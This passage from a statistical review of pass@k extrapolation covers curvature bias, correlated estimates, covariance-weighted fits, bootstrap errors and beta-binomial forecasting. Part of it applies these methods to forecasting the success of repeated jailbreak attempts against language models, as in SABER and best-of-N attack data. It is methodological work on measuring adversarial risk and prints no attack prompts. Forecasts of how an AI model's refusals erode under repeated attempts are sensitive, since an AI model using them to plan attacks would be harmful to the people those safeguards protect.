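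The same effect may partly explain why the fitted exponents of the Pythia models rise with size, from 0.194 to 0.370. For three beta distributions with the same tail exponent of 0.3 but a pass@1 of 0.03%, 0.27% and 9%, form (a) lines from k = 1 to k = 10,000 have exponents of 0.27, 0.32 and 0.36. A stronger model can therefore get a higher fitted exponent because it starts further along the curve, even if its left tail is the same. But the Pythia exponents are more spread out than these, and the largest model's pass@1 is only a few per cent, so the tails probably differ too.

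### When a few tasks are much harder than the rest

In the beta example, form (b) forecasts too much failure. A different distribution of tasks produces the opposite error, which is the more worrying one for anybody counting on a model to solve the remaining problems. Kazdan and colleagues illustrate it with a failure rate made of two power laws,

R(k) = A·k^(−α) + B·k^(−β),

where A is much larger than B, and α is larger than β. (These are not the parameters of a beta distribution.) The A term dominates at small k because it is bigger, and the B term dominates at large k because it falls more slowly. A regression on small k fits the wrong one.

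Suppose A = 0.8, α = 0.8, B = 0.1 and β = 0.2. The two terms are equal at k = 32. The failure rate is 0.9 at k = 1 and 0.19 at k = 10, and a form (b) line through those points has an exponent of 0.68. At k = 1,000 the line gives a failure rate of 0.0085, but the true rate is 0.028, more than three times as high. At k = 10,000 the true rate is nine times the forecast.

Running 100 attempts still gives a forecast that is too low, even though the measured range then includes the crossover at k = 32. A line through k = 10 and k = 100 forecasts 0.006 at k = 10,000, but the true value is 0.016. The error remains because the slope changes gradually on either side of the crossover. It is 0.60 at k = 10, 0.40 at k = 100, 0.27 at k = 1,000 and still 0.22 at k = 10,000.

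This drift follows from a general rule about sums of power laws. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) studies how the effort needed to keep a model to a fixed safety standard grows with the size of the model. If that effort is a sum of power laws with positive coefficients, the local exponent changes at a rate equal to the variance of the terms' exponents, each weighted by its term's current share of the total. A variance is never negative, so the local exponent never decreases as models grow, and Canale concludes that fits to small models underestimate the exponents that govern large ones.

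The same algebra applies to failure rates with the sign reversed, because these power laws fall as k grows. The exponent b can only decrease as k grows, so a form (b) line fitted at small k always predicts too little failure at large k. In the example, the two terms have equal shares at k = 32 and the variance is 0.09, so the local exponent there is falling at a rate of about 0.2 per tenfold increase in k.

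The beta distribution does not follow this rule because one of its terms is negative. Its failure rate expands as a multiple of k^(−0.3) minus a smaller multiple of k^(−1.3), and so on, and the subtraction makes the curve start out too flat. The sign of the terms that are not yet negligible determines whether an extended form (b) line is too pessimistic or too optimistic.

An ordinary mixture of tasks behaves the same way as the two-term formula, though no real benchmark follows that formula exactly at small k. Suppose that 90% of a benchmark's tasks have p spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the other 10% have p drawn from a Beta(0.3, 3) distribution. The local exponent in form (b) rises from 0.43 at k = 1 to 0.62 at k = 10 because of the head start. It then falls to 0.44, 0.33 and 0.31 at k = 100, 1,000 and 10,000, as fewer easy tasks are left to solve. A line through k = 10 and k = 100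 forecasts 0.36% failure at k = 10,000, but the true figure is 0.86%. Form (a) forecasts 0.33%, which is no better.

Benchmarks that pool several sources probably often look like this, as do sets of harmful requests where a model's developers have guarded a few topics much more heavily than the rest. The hard group may account for less than half of the failures at k = 10 but nearly all of them at k = 10,000.

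Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that something similar happens in training. If a model's loss is a sum of terms that shrink at different rates, a clean power law may appear only at high compute, which would justify the common practice of leaving the smallest models out of a fit. The equivalent for pass@k is to drop the smallest values of k, but that works only if the evaluator has enough attempts to get past the crossover. The evaluator also cannot tell from the measured points whether another crossover lies beyond them.

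### When there is no power law to find

In every example so far the local exponent does eventually settle. On some benchmarks it never does.

If the hardest task has a success probability p_min well above zero, the failure rate eventually falls exponentially with k. Once that task accounts for nearly all of the failure, the local exponent in form (b) is about k × p_min, so it doubles whenever k doubles. Schaeffer and colleagues show that the power law turns into an exponential for two distributions with a lower limit on p. They also use this to explain the fast-falling curve of Llama 3 8B in the attack data.

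A line fitted before the turn overestimates the failure rate at large k. Suppose the tasks' values of p are spread evenly on a log scale between 0.001 and 0.1. Lines through k = 10 and k = 100 forecast a pass@1,000 of 87% in form (a) and 81% in form (b), but the true value is 95%. In an attack test, this is the more dangerous direction of error because the model seems more resistant to repeated attempts than it is.

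The failure rate can fall faster than any power law even when the per-problem success rate p has no sharp lower limit. If the density of p vanishes near zero like exp(−c/p), a case that *Don't Let Gains FADE* covers, the failure rate falls roughly as exp(−a√k) for some constant a > 0.

Singh and Singh found a real case in the 10,000-attempt data. Of 127 GSM8K problems, Llama-3-70B-Instruct had a success rate above 20% on all but one, which it solved 13 times in 10,000. Almost all of the failure beyond the first few dozen attempts comes from this problem. By their figures, the failure rate is 0.74% at k = 50 and 0.69% at k = 100, so the curve looks nearly flat, and a form (b) line through these points forecasts 0.56% at k = 1,000. The actual rate there is 0.21%, and at k = 10,000 it is practically zero. An evaluator who stopped at 100 attempts might well have mistaken the flat stretch for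 a ceiling on pass@k.

Real ceilings come from tasks with p exactly zero. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) proves that these tasks hold pass@k below 1 minus their share of the benchmark. With such a ceiling, the local exponent in form (b) falls to zero as k grows.

Kazdan and colleagues construct an extreme case in which half the tasks have p = 0.3 and the other half are impossible. Pass@k cannot exceed 50%, but extrapolating a line through k = 1 and k = 10 gives a pass@1,000 of 90% in form (a) and 81% in form (b). Few evaluators would make this mistake if they measured a longer range of k, since the curve is visibly flat by k = 20.

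A small ceiling on top of a gradual curve is much harder to spot. Suppose 10% of tasks are impossible and the other 90% follow the Beta(0.3, 3) distribution. The local exponent in form (b) is 0.20 at k = 10 and 0.22 at k = 100. This is about as straight as such curves get, because the head start raises the exponent while the ceiling lowers it. Extending the line through those two points to k = 10,000 gives a forecast of 14.6% failure, and the form (a) line gives 10.7%. The actual failure rate is 17.6%, mostly from the impossible tasks.

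An evaluator also cannot establish that a task is impossible by watching it fail. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) distinguishes a strict ceiling, where some outcomes have no chance of success, from a practical barrier, where the chances are too small to overcome at any feasible budget but the eventual limit is still 100%. On CodeContests, Llama-3-70B-Instruct had no successes on 87 of 140 tasks in 10,000 attempts. Singh and Singh used these data to calculate failure at k = 1,000 in two ways. Taking the observed success rates at face value, so that those 87 tasks have p = 0, gives 71.3%. A standard statistical adjustment, which assigns each of those tasks a p of about 1 in 20,000, gives 67.8%. The results differ by 3.5 percentage points even though this k is well within the range of the data. By k = 100,000, the 87 tasks would contribute 62 points of failure under the first assumption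 and less than one point under the second.

### The bias from taking logarithms

This bias would be present even if the points were measured perfectly. Noise in real measurements adds a further, usually small, bias when we take the logarithm of each estimate.

The estimator of Chen and colleagues is unbiased for pass@k, but the logarithm of an unbiased estimate is not an unbiased estimate of the logarithm. Suppose the true failure rate is 20% and the measured rate is equally likely to be 10% or 30%. The measurements average 20%. Their logarithms average the logarithm of 17.3%, because the logarithm drops further for a low measurement than it rises for an equally high one. In general, the average of log R comes out too low by about

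variance of the estimate / (2R²).

Sampling noise biases log R by an amount that depends on k. Kazdan and colleagues show that for one task with n attempts, the variance of the estimate is p(1 − p)/n at k = 1 and (1 − p)^n − (1 − p)^(2n) at k = n. For the aggregate curve over m tasks, the variance at k = n is therefore (R(n) − R(2n))/m. In the Beta(0.3, 3) example with 128 tasks and 100 attempts each, the standard deviation at k = 100 is about 2.2 percentage points. The resulting bias in log R is about 0.002, and it is smaller at k = 1. This changes the fitted exponent by about 0.001 at most, whereas the curvature in the same example causes errors of 0.1 or more.

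In form (a), the sign of the bias depends on pass@k. On average, noise raises log(−log pass@k) where pass@k is below 37% and lowers it where pass@k is above 37%. If the measured range runs from rare to frequent success, the left end of the line therefore moves up and the right end moves down, and both changes make the fitted exponent too large. Minimising the error in pass@k itself, as Brown and colleagues did, avoids this bias.

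The bias matters mainly when very few tasks remain unsolved. If the tasks are a random sample from a larger population, and N of them are expected to be unsolved at k = n, the bias in log R is roughly −1/(2N). Its size is about 1% when N is 40 and 10% when N is 5. When N is 2, the approximation gives 25% but is no longer reliable, because there is a fair chance that every task is solved and log R is undefined. Dropping the point whenever this happens keeps only the samples with at least one unsolved task, which pushes the average back up. Unlike the bias from curvature, this bias shrinks with more tasks, in proportion to 1/m.

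## Why the points on the curve are correlated, and how uncertain the forecast is

Repeating the whole measurement would give a slightly different curve, and so a different line and a different forecast. The size of that difference is hard to judge from a plot because all the points come from the same attempts and share most of their errors. With 100 attempts per task, the plot can show 100 points lying along a smooth curve. An ordinary regression treats their errors as independent, so it gives a misleadingly small standard error for the slope, which is the typical distance between the estimated slope and its average over repeated measurements.

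### Every point comes from the same counts

The estimator of Chen and colleagues uses only one fact about each task, the number of successes c in n attempts. Kazdan and colleagues show how each estimate for a task follows from the one before it:

estimate at k + 1 = estimate at k + (1 − estimate at k) × c/(n − k).

The last term is the chance that a group of k attempts all fail, multiplied by the chance that one more attempt, picked from the remaining n − k, succeeds. With 10 attempts and 2 successes, the estimate is 0.2 at k = 1, 0.2 + 0.8 × 2/9 = 0.378 at k = 2, and 0.378 + 0.622 × 2/8 = 0.533 at k = 3, all computed from the same 10 attempts.

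| Successes in 10 attempts | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 5 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.378 | 0.533 | 0.778 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.533 | 0.708 | 0.917 | 1 |

One more success on this task would have raised the estimate at every k below 9. Kazdan and colleagues state as a lemma that when some but not all of the attempts at a task succeed, the estimate at one k determines the estimate at every other k. The lemma needs a small exception for estimates of 1, as the last column shows. The estimate is 1 whenever k is larger than the number of failures, so a 1 at k = 10 could come from one success or from nine.

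### The curve and the histogram of counts

For a whole benchmark, one point no longer determines the others, because many different sets of counts have the same average. But all n points together determine how many tasks had each count.

A case with three attempts per task is small enough to work by hand. Let h0, h1, h2 and h3 be the shares of tasks with 0, 1, 2 and 3 successes. Applying the estimator to each count and averaging gives the estimated failure rates:

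- R(3) = h0
- R(2) = h0 + h1/3
- R(1) = h0 + 2·h1/3 + h2/3

If the shares h0, h1, h2 and h3 are 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, the failure rates R(3), R(2) and R(1) are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.667. These three rates are enough to recover the shares. R(3) gives h0 = 0.4 directly, R(2) then gives h1 = 3 × (0.5 − 0.4) = 0.3, R(1) gives h2 = 0.2, and h3 is the remainder. The same steps work for any n, because each equation from R(n) down to R(1) adds exactly one new share. The curve from k = 1 to k = n is therefore an invertible linear function of the histogram of counts, and it loses only the information about which task had which count.

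Computing pass@k at 100 values of k instead of 10 reveals more of the histogram but adds no data. The pass@k values for all n choices of k together contain all the information in the histogram.

Singh and Singh prove a companion result that the distribution of counts contains exactly the same information as the averages of p, p², and so on up to p^n. Such conversions are very sensitive to rounding. When they calculated bounds from these averages for four sets of real data, ordinary 16-digit arithmetic was enough at n = 16 but failed on all four at n = 32. At n = 64, two of the four needed more than 50 digits. Converting the curve back to counts is similarly sensitive. To recover the share of tasks with exactly 50 successes out of 100, an evaluator has to multiply values on the curve by numbers of 10^29 and more and let the products cancel. Neighbouring points are so nearly redundant that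 most of the differences between histograms appear only far beyond the decimal places anyone would plot.

The n points on the curve are a complete record of the counts, but an unweighted regression uses them poorly. It reduces them to an intercept and a slope as if every point were equally reliable and independent of the others.

### How much the points vary, and how much they vary together

Some points on the curve are more reliable than others. For a single task, Kazdan and colleagues' formulas from the previous section give a variance of p(1 − p)/n when k = 1 and (1 − p)^n − (1 − p)^(2n) when k = n.

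The covariance between those two estimates, which measures how far they err in the same direction, takes only a few lines to derive. The estimate at k = 1 is c/n. The estimate at k = n is 1 if c is at least 1, and 0 otherwise. Their product always equals c/n, because when c is 0 both sides are 0. The average of the product is therefore p. Subtracting the product of the two averages leaves

p − p × (1 − (1 − p)^n) = p(1 − p)^n.

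This is positive whenever p is strictly between 0 and 1. An unusually good run of attempts raises both ends of the curve.

For values of k in between, *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* gives the exact variance, and its argument extends to covariances. If two groups of attempts, of sizes k and l, are picked at random from the same n and share r attempts, they contain k + l − r different attempts, so every attempt in both groups fails with probability (1 − p)^(k+l−r). If the groups shared no attempts, that probability would be (1 − p)^(k+l). The covariance is the average difference between these two probabilities over all possible overlaps.

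In an example with 100 tasks, each with p = 0.01 and 100 attempts, averaging over the tasks divides every variance and covariance by 100. Dividing an error in pass@k by pass@k × (−log pass@k) converts it to the log(−log) scale of form (a), and this conversion is accurate as long as the error is small.

| | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 50 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True pass@k | 1.0% | 9.6% | 39.5% | 63.4% |
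| Standard error of pass@k | 0.001 | 0.009 | 0.032 | 0.048 |
| Standard error on the log(−log) scale | 0.022 | 0.041 | 0.088 | 0.167 |
| Correlation with the estimate at k = 1 | 1 | 0.998 | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| Correlation with the estimate at k = 100 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 1 |

On the scale used to fit the line, the estimate at k = 100 has about 60 times the variance of the estimate at k = 1. The estimates at k = 1 and k = 10 have a correlation of 0.998, so for most purposes they can be treated as a single measurement.

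The correlation between distant points is weaker when tasks differ in difficulty. On a benchmark of 128 tasks whose success rates follow the Beta(0.3, 3) distribution used earlier, again with 100 attempts each, the correlation between k = 1 and k = 100 is about 0.16. Most of the noise at k = 1 comes from the easier tasks, whose success counts vary most, while the noise at k = 100 comes from whether the model happened to solve each hard task at least once.

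### What this does to an ordinary regression

Correlation does not by itself bias the forecast. The forecast at a target k is the height of the least-squares line there, which is a weighted sum of the points, and correlation between the terms of a weighted sum does not change its average. If the true curve were straight and each point were right on average, the forecast would also be right on average.

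The standard error that regression software prints is too small, because the software assumes that points scatter independently around the line and estimates the noise from the size of that scatter. Correlated points tend to miss the true line together, so they stay close to the fitted line even when it is in the wrong place. For example, if the true curve is a straight line with the noise in the table above, and the fit uses k = 1, 10 and 100, the usual formula gives a standard error of about 0.11 for the forecast at k = 10,000 on the log(−log) scale, while the true figure is about 0.30. Adding more values of k makes the discrepancy worse, because the formula shrinks the standard error as if each one were independent evidence.

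Economists face the same problem when they estimate a power-law exponent, for example for city sizes, by regressing log rank on log size. The points are correlated because each observation's rank depends on how many others are larger. Gabaix and Ibragimov (2009), in *RANK-1/2*, simulated this regression on data from an exact power law with exponent 1. With the 50 largest observations, the average reported standard error was 0.024, but the estimates had a standard deviation of 0.185. With 500 observations, the figures were 0.004 and 0.063, so the understatement grew from a factor of about 8 to about 16. Gabaix and Ibragimov derived a correct standard error for this regression, the estimated exponent times √(2/N) for N observations. This formula does not apply to pass@k curves, because their covariances are different.

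*Power-law distributions in empirical data* (2007) describes the same problem with lines fitted to cumulative distributions, where each point is its neighbour plus a small increment. The fitted exponent can be fairly accurate, but its reported error is usually far too small.

Other visual checks also fail to separate a real bend from noise. Inspecting the residuals, the gaps between the points and the line, works when noise scatters the points, but the noise on a pass@k curve is as smooth as the signal. The estimated curve is an average of smooth curves, one per task, so it looks smooth whether there are ten tasks or ten thousand. A bend in it may be real or may come from chance results that affect many values of k at once.

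A high R², the share of the variation in the points that the line accounts for, is no better as evidence. *Power-law distributions in empirical data* points out that a low R² can rule out a power law, but that other distributions can also produce a high R². On the previous section's benchmark with a hard minority of 10%, a form (b) line fitted to the exact failure rates at k = 1, 10 and 100 has an R² of 0.9996, yet it predicts less than half the true failure rate at k = 10,000.

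### Weighting the points by their covariance

Generalized least squares is the standard method for fitting points that are correlated and unequally noisy. It weights the residuals by the inverse of the covariance matrix, which contains the variance of each point and the covariance of each pair. Noisy points then count for less, and two points that always move together count for little more than one. If the straight line is the correct model and the matrix is known, the method's estimates have the smallest variance of any unbiased estimates that are weighted sums of the points.

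Neither condition holds here, and the method is fragile without them. In the benchmark with p = 0.01, when the estimates at k = 1 and k = 10 are rescaled to have equal variance, the variance of their sum is almost a thousand times that of their difference. The covariance matrix is therefore nearly singular (close to having no inverse), and its inverse gives the difference almost a thousand times the weight of the sum. As a result, the fit puts the most weight on matching the slope between k = 1 and k = 10. That would be sensible if the curve were exactly straight, but a power law usually describes it worst at small k.

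Yoon, Jang and colleagues (2011) describe a case of this failure from particle physics in *Trouble shooting for covariance fitting in highly correlated data*. They fitted a three-parameter curve to four points from a simulation. The variance in the least noisy direction was four orders of magnitude smaller than in the noisiest. Their formula left out some small terms, which would normally be harmless, but the fit magnified the error by the inverse of that tiny variance. The curve missed the data points. It matched the least noisy direction, which made up only 0.015% of the data, to within a third of a standard error, but was off by about 1.7 standard errors in each of the two directions that made up nearly all the rest.

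The same thing happens to a pass@k curve. Here is generalized least squares in form (a), applied to the exact values for the tasks with p = 0.01:

| k | True pass@k | Fitted pass@k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 0.6% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 5.9% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 20.4% |

The fitted line lies below all three points. Extended to k = 10,000, it forecasts 61%, which is less than the model has already achieved with 100 attempts. The true value is indistinguishable from 100%, and an unweighted line through the same points forecasts 95%. The fitted line is too low because the covariance matrix implies that three points are most likely to stray from a straight line by all coming out too high together, the noisiest by the most, and the fit corrects for that error. Here the points are exact, and they stray from a line because the curve is not a power law. This is a severe case, since a benchmark of identical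 tasks gives a curve about as far from a power law as a curve can get. Adding tasks would not help, because it would shrink every entry in the matrix by the same factor and leave the fitted line unchanged.

The evaluator also has to estimate the covariance matrix, and the obvious way is to measure how the pass@k estimates vary from task to task. With p = 0.01 and 100 attempts per task, hardly any task is solved more than four or five times, so the 100 tasks have only five or six different success counts. Each count determines the whole curve. A covariance matrix computed from six distinct curves has rank at most five, so the 100-by-100 matrix has no inverse.

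Yoon and colleagues list several ways around the problem. The simplest is to ignore the covariances and keep only the variances, and another is to drop the directions with the smallest variance. The method in Bruno and Sommer (2022), *On fits to correlated and auto-correlated data*, seems better for a forecast. The analyst fits with any reasonable weights, then uses the covariance matrix, without inverting it, to calculate how large the misfit should be if the model is right. Bruno and Sommer add that weights unrelated to the noise may suit an extrapolation. For example, points could get more weight the closer they are to where the forecast is wanted, which for pass@k would favour the largest measured values of k.

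The evaluator should reject the power law for the three points above under their check, because the squared misfit of the unweighted line is about 61 times what sampling noise alone would produce on average.

### How the error grows with the target

An honest standard error for the forecast needs only the weights on the points and their covariances. A line through two points makes the arithmetic easy. Let t be the log of the target k divided by log n. A line through k = 1 and k = n, read at the target, gives

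forecast = (1 − t) × (value at k = 1) + t × (value at k = n).

For n = 100 and a target of 10,000, t is 2, so the weights are −1 and 2. The forecast doubles any error at k = 100. On the log(−log) scale its variance is

0.022² + 4 × 0.167² − 4 × 0.76 × 0.022 × 0.167,

which gives a standard error of about 0.32. The correlation helps slightly here. Independent points would give 0.33, because when both ends of a line rise together its slope changes less.

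| Target k | Forecast pass@k | Standard error on the log(−log) scale | Standard error in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.4% | 0.17 | 4.8 |
| 1,000 | 86.6% | 0.24 | 3.0 |
| 10,000 | 95.6% | 0.32 | 1.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 99.6% | 0.47 | 0.2 |

Each tenfold increase in the target k adds about 0.075 to the standard error on the log(−log) scale. The error shrinks in percentage points, but only because the forecast approaches 100%. The failure rate shows the uncertainty better. At k = 10,000, its 95% range is 2.4% to 8.1%, more than a factor of three. Halving the standard error would take four times as many tasks.

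The range in this example shows where the fitted line would land if the evaluator ran the test again, so it measures variance but leaves out the bias from curvature. The true curve is not a power law, so the model's real failure rate after 10,000 attempts, which is practically zero, is well outside the range.

Dropping the smallest values of k to reduce that bias increases the variance. The forecast at k = 10,000 has a standard error of 0.32 when the line runs through k = 1 and k = 100, 0.44 when it runs through k = 10 and k = 100, and 0.76 when it runs through k = 50 and k = 100. Adding k = 10 to the fit on k = 1 and k = 100 lowers the standard error only from 0.32 to 0.30.

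### New attempts or new tasks

All of these figures describe the variation that comes from making new attempts at the same tasks. This is the relevant variation for forecasting how this model would do on this benchmark with 10,000 attempts. A forecast for competition problems in general, or for harmful requests of a certain type, has a second source of noise, because a different sample of tasks would have given a different curve.

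Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates the two for an average score. In the notation used here, the variance of the estimated pass@1 is

(variance of p across tasks + average of p(1 − p)/n) / m.

More attempts shrink the second term but don't change the first. In Miller's example, where p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, going from one attempt per task to two cuts the total variance by a third, and no number of attempts can cut it by more than two thirds.

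A task chosen at random has at least one success in n attempts with probability 1 − R(n), so the variance of the pass@n estimate is R(n)(1 − R(n))/m with both sources of noise. With the tasks fixed, it is (R(n) − R(2n))/m. The covariance between the pass@1 and pass@n estimates, with both sources, is pass@1 × R(n)/m. The next table applies these formulas to the 128 tasks from the Beta(0.3, 3) distribution, with 100 attempts each. The forecast comes from a form (a) line through the exact values at k = 1 and k = 100, which gives 93.3% at k = 10,000, compared with a true value of 91.5%.

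| | New attempts, same tasks | New attempts, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error of pass@1, percentage points | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Standard error of pass@100, percentage points | 2.2 | 4.2 |
| Correlation between the two | 0.16 | 0.46 |
| Standard error of the forecast, log(−log) scale | 0.16 | 0.29 |
| 95% range for the forecast | 91.0% to 95.1% | 88.6% to 96.1% |

At k = 1, almost all of the variance comes from the choice of tasks, but at k = 100, more than a quarter comes from the attempts.

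Treating all n × m attempts as independent observations is a common mistake. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* simulates a test with 20 tasks and 20 attempts at each. Pooling the 400 results gives a standard error of 0.025 for the average success rate over the population of tasks, while keeping the tasks separate gives 0.073. The pooled standard error keeps shrinking with more attempts per task, even though the evaluator has still seen only 20 tasks.

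The easiest way to get a standard error for a forecast is usually a bootstrap, which means resampling the data many times, redoing the whole fit each time, and measuring how much the forecasts vary. Miller considers this unnecessary for a simple average but allows it for complicated estimators, and an extrapolated line is one. The resulting standard error depends on which units the evaluator resamples.

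To include the uncertainty from the choice of tasks, the evaluator can draw m tasks with replacement and keep each task's count unchanged. This covers both sources of uncertainty, because the counts already contain the noise from the attempts. Resampling the attempts within each drawn task as well would count that noise twice. If the tasks come in groups, such as several phrasings of one harmful request, the evaluator should draw whole groups. Miller found that allowing for the groups tripled the standard error on a reading test with many questions about each passage.

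We can hold the benchmark fixed by keeping every task and redrawing its n attempts from the observed results, but this works badly at the right-hand end of the curve. A task with one success in 100 attempts loses it in 37% of the redraws, and a task with no successes can never gain one. (This is also why a task with no successes gets an estimated standard error of zero, as described in the *Framework*.) In the benchmark where every p is 0.01, the measured pass@100 averages 63%, but the redrawn values average 47%. Their standard error is also too small, at about 3.3 percentage points instead of 4.8.

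This problem can't be fully fixed, because the correct variance at k = n depends on R(2n), which lies outside the measured range. For k up to n/2, the evaluator can estimate the variance without bias by using the ordinary estimator at 2k. For larger k, the evaluator can resample tasks to get a conservative estimate. Resampling adds the noise from choosing tasks to the noise from the attempts, so on average it overstates the uncertainty for a fixed benchmark, by a factor of about 1.8 in the Beta(0.3, 3) example.

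Resampling the points on the curve captures neither source, because it treats the points as independent. So error bars labelled "bootstrap", like those on Kazdan and colleagues' plots of competing forecasts, are hard to interpret unless the reader knows what was resampled.

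## Forecasting from the distribution of success probabilities instead

A distribution-based forecast uses each task's count of c successes in n attempts directly, whereas a curve fit first converts these counts, one per task, into as many as n correlated points. The evaluator fits a distribution to the tasks' success probabilities p and averages 1 − (1 − p)^k over it. This average can be computed for any k, including values far above n.

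Treating the observed rates c/n as the distribution gives a task with no successes p = 0, so the forecast leaves it unsolved at every k. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses this method as its naive baseline. In the Beta(0.3, 3) example, 33% of tasks have no success in 100 attempts, so the naive forecast can never exceed 67%, while the true pass@k at 10,000 is 91.5%. The evaluator has to spread those unsolved tasks over a range of small values of p, which requires assuming a shape for the distribution. Most of the methods below assume a beta distribution, partly because pass@k then has the exact formula used earlier, 1 − B(α, β + k) / B(α, β).

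Levi's 2024 model multiplies this formula by a ceiling to allow for tasks the language model never solves. It is written for failure probabilities, so Levi's β is the α used here. Unlike a straight line, the formula includes the bend at small k, so the fit does not need the power law to hold there. But Levi still fitted the aggregate curve, whose points are correlated and unequally noisy. The later methods use results from the individual tasks instead.

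### Fitting a distribution to binned rates

The obvious next step is to fit a beta distribution to the observed rates by maximum likelihood, but this breaks down at once. The likelihood contains the logarithm of each rate, and many rates are zero. Schaeffer and colleagues got around this by sorting tasks into bins:

1. Compute c/n for each task.
2. Set an upper limit for p, slightly above the largest observed rate.
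3. Divide the range below that limit into bins spaced on a log scale. The lowest bin runs from 0 to 1/n and holds every task with no successes.
4. Choose the distribution's parameters to maximise the likelihood of the number of tasks in each bin.
5. Read off the exponent, or compute pass@k from the fitted distribution.

The upper limit is there because the highest success rate on a hard benchmark may be only 0.01 or 0.1, while an ordinary beta distribution extends to 1. Rescaling p leaves the exponent at α. Schaeffer and colleagues also used the Kumaraswamy distribution, which is similar to the beta and has density proportional to p^(α−1)·(1 − p^α)^(β−1). It behaves the same way near zero, and the probability of each bin is easier to calculate.

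In step 5, reading α directly from the fitted distribution is safer. Their diagram of the method shows the evaluator simulating a pass@k curve and fitting a line to it, which can reintroduce the bias from curvature even if the fitted distribution is exactly right.

Kazdan and colleagues make two criticisms of this method. The first is that it sets the upper limit at (n + 1)/n times the largest observed rate. This rule resembles the best estimator for a uniform distribution, but it has no justification for a scaled beta. If n = 4 and one task is solved on every attempt, the upper limit is 1.25, which is impossible for a probability.

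Their second criticism is that binning puts too much weight near zero. They drew 10,000 values of p evenly between 0 and 1, simulated 100 attempts at each task, and fitted the binned distribution to the results. The fitted density was visibly too high near zero, and with 10,000 tasks, sampling noise is not a plausible explanation. A forecast from such a fit includes too many nearly impossible tasks, so it is too low at large k.

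They attribute the error to the bins being wider at small values of p. On a log scale, the lowest bin is indeed wider because it extends to zero, and the fit uses only the number of tasks in it, not their positions. But this alone does not explain why the error should always be in the same direction. Binning also treats the observed rate as if it were p, which pushes the other way in the Beta(0.3, 3) example because 37% of tasks have p below 0.01, but only 33% are expected to fail all 100 attempts. The size and direction of the error may well therefore depend on the bins and the benchmark. In any case, an evaluator who has the counts does not need to bin them.

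### The likelihood of the raw counts

Kazdan and colleagues use the beta-binomial model. For a task with a known p, the number of successes in n attempts follows a binomial distribution. Averaging over a beta distribution of p gives the probability of seeing c successes on a task whose p is unknown:

Pr(c) = C(n, c) · B(c + α, n − c + β) / B(α, β).

The evaluator multiplies these probabilities over all tasks, finds the α and β that maximize the product, and puts them into the formula for pass@k. Tasks with no successes need no special treatment, because for c = 0 the expression reduces to B(α, n + β)/B(α, β), which is the model's failure rate at n attempts.

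Dividing Pr(1) by Pr(0) shows where the information about the left tail comes from:

Pr(1) / Pr(0) = nα / (n + β − 1).

When n is much larger than β, the expected ratio of tasks with exactly one success to tasks with none is close to α. With 128 tasks from the Beta(0.3, 3) distribution and 100 attempts each, the evaluator should expect about 43 tasks with no success and 13 with exactly one. If α were 0.6, the ratio would be about twice as high. The tasks that the model has solved in only a few attempts are therefore the main evidence about those it has not solved yet.

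This removes two faults of the curve fit. Each task enters the likelihood once, and attempts at different tasks are independent, so there are no correlated points and no covariance matrix to invert. The binomial part of the model accounts for the noise in each count, so the evaluator does not have to choose weights.

The likelihood also allows tasks to have different numbers of attempts, because each task's term uses its own n. The standard regression needs the same n for every task. The likelihood remains valid when earlier results determine which task to try next or when to stop, so it suits data like Hughes and colleagues', where attempts at a request ended after a success.

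Kazdan and colleagues take advantage of this by spending more attempts on hard tasks. Their rule picks the tasks with the fewest successes so far and, among those, tries the one with the fewest attempts. As motivation, they show that if the evaluator knew every p and used the naive estimator, the number of attempts at a task that minimises the variance would be proportional to

√(p · (1 − p)^(2k−1)).

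This is largest at p = 1/(2k), or 0.00005 for a target of 10,000. They only conjecture that a similar result holds for the beta-binomial forecast. The rule also assumes that no task is impossible. If one is, the lowest number of successes stays at zero, so every solvable task gets no more attempts after its first success, and the rest of the budget goes to tasks that have never succeeded.

They also derived an exact likelihood for the scaled beta distribution, so the upper limit does not have to be guessed separately. This likelihood is awkward to compute because it is a sum of large terms with alternating signs. They found that the extra parameter did not improve forecasts.

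### Anchoring the forecast to a measured rate

Feng and colleagues call their method SABER, short for scaling-aware Best-of-N estimation of risk. It fits the same beta-binomial likelihood to attack data, then uses the large-k approximation in place of the exact formula:

ASR@k ≈ 1 − (Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)) · k^(−α).

The simplest version, which they call the plug-in estimator, puts the fitted α and β straight into this formula. Their preferred version also uses the measured attack success rate at n. The formula gives a failure rate at n and another at the target k, and the constant in front cancels when one is divided by the other. What remains is

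ASR@k ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) · (n/k)^α.

This is a form (b) line that passes through the measured point at k = n, but its slope comes from the fitted distribution instead of the other points on the curve. Feng and colleagues give two reasons for anchoring the line there. The forecast no longer depends directly on β, and if the true distribution is not quite a beta, the line at least starts at the measured rate.

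In the Beta(0.3, 3) example with n = 100, the measured failure rate averages 0.334. Multiplying it by (100/10,000)^0.3, or 0.251, gives a forecast failure rate of 0.084. The forecast ASR@k is therefore 91.6%, compared with a true value of 91.5%.

Anchoring requires the power law to hold from n onward. On the harder benchmark from earlier, with the same α but a β of about 111, the curve is still bending at k = 100. Even with the exact α, the anchored formula gives 79% at k = 10,000, compared with a true value of 74%. Feng and colleagues offer a correction, which replaces each number of attempts k by k + β + (α − 1)/2. This is the same head start that appeared in the local exponent. It removes nearly all of the error but makes the forecast depend on β again. In their own data, the fitted β ranged from 0.44 to 16 across twelve combinations of attack, model and judge, so leaving out the correction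 at n = 100 would understate the failure rate by about a tenth at most. They also suggest anchoring at a single attempt when requests have unequal numbers of attempts. That seems unwise without the correction, since the power law fits worst at k = 1.

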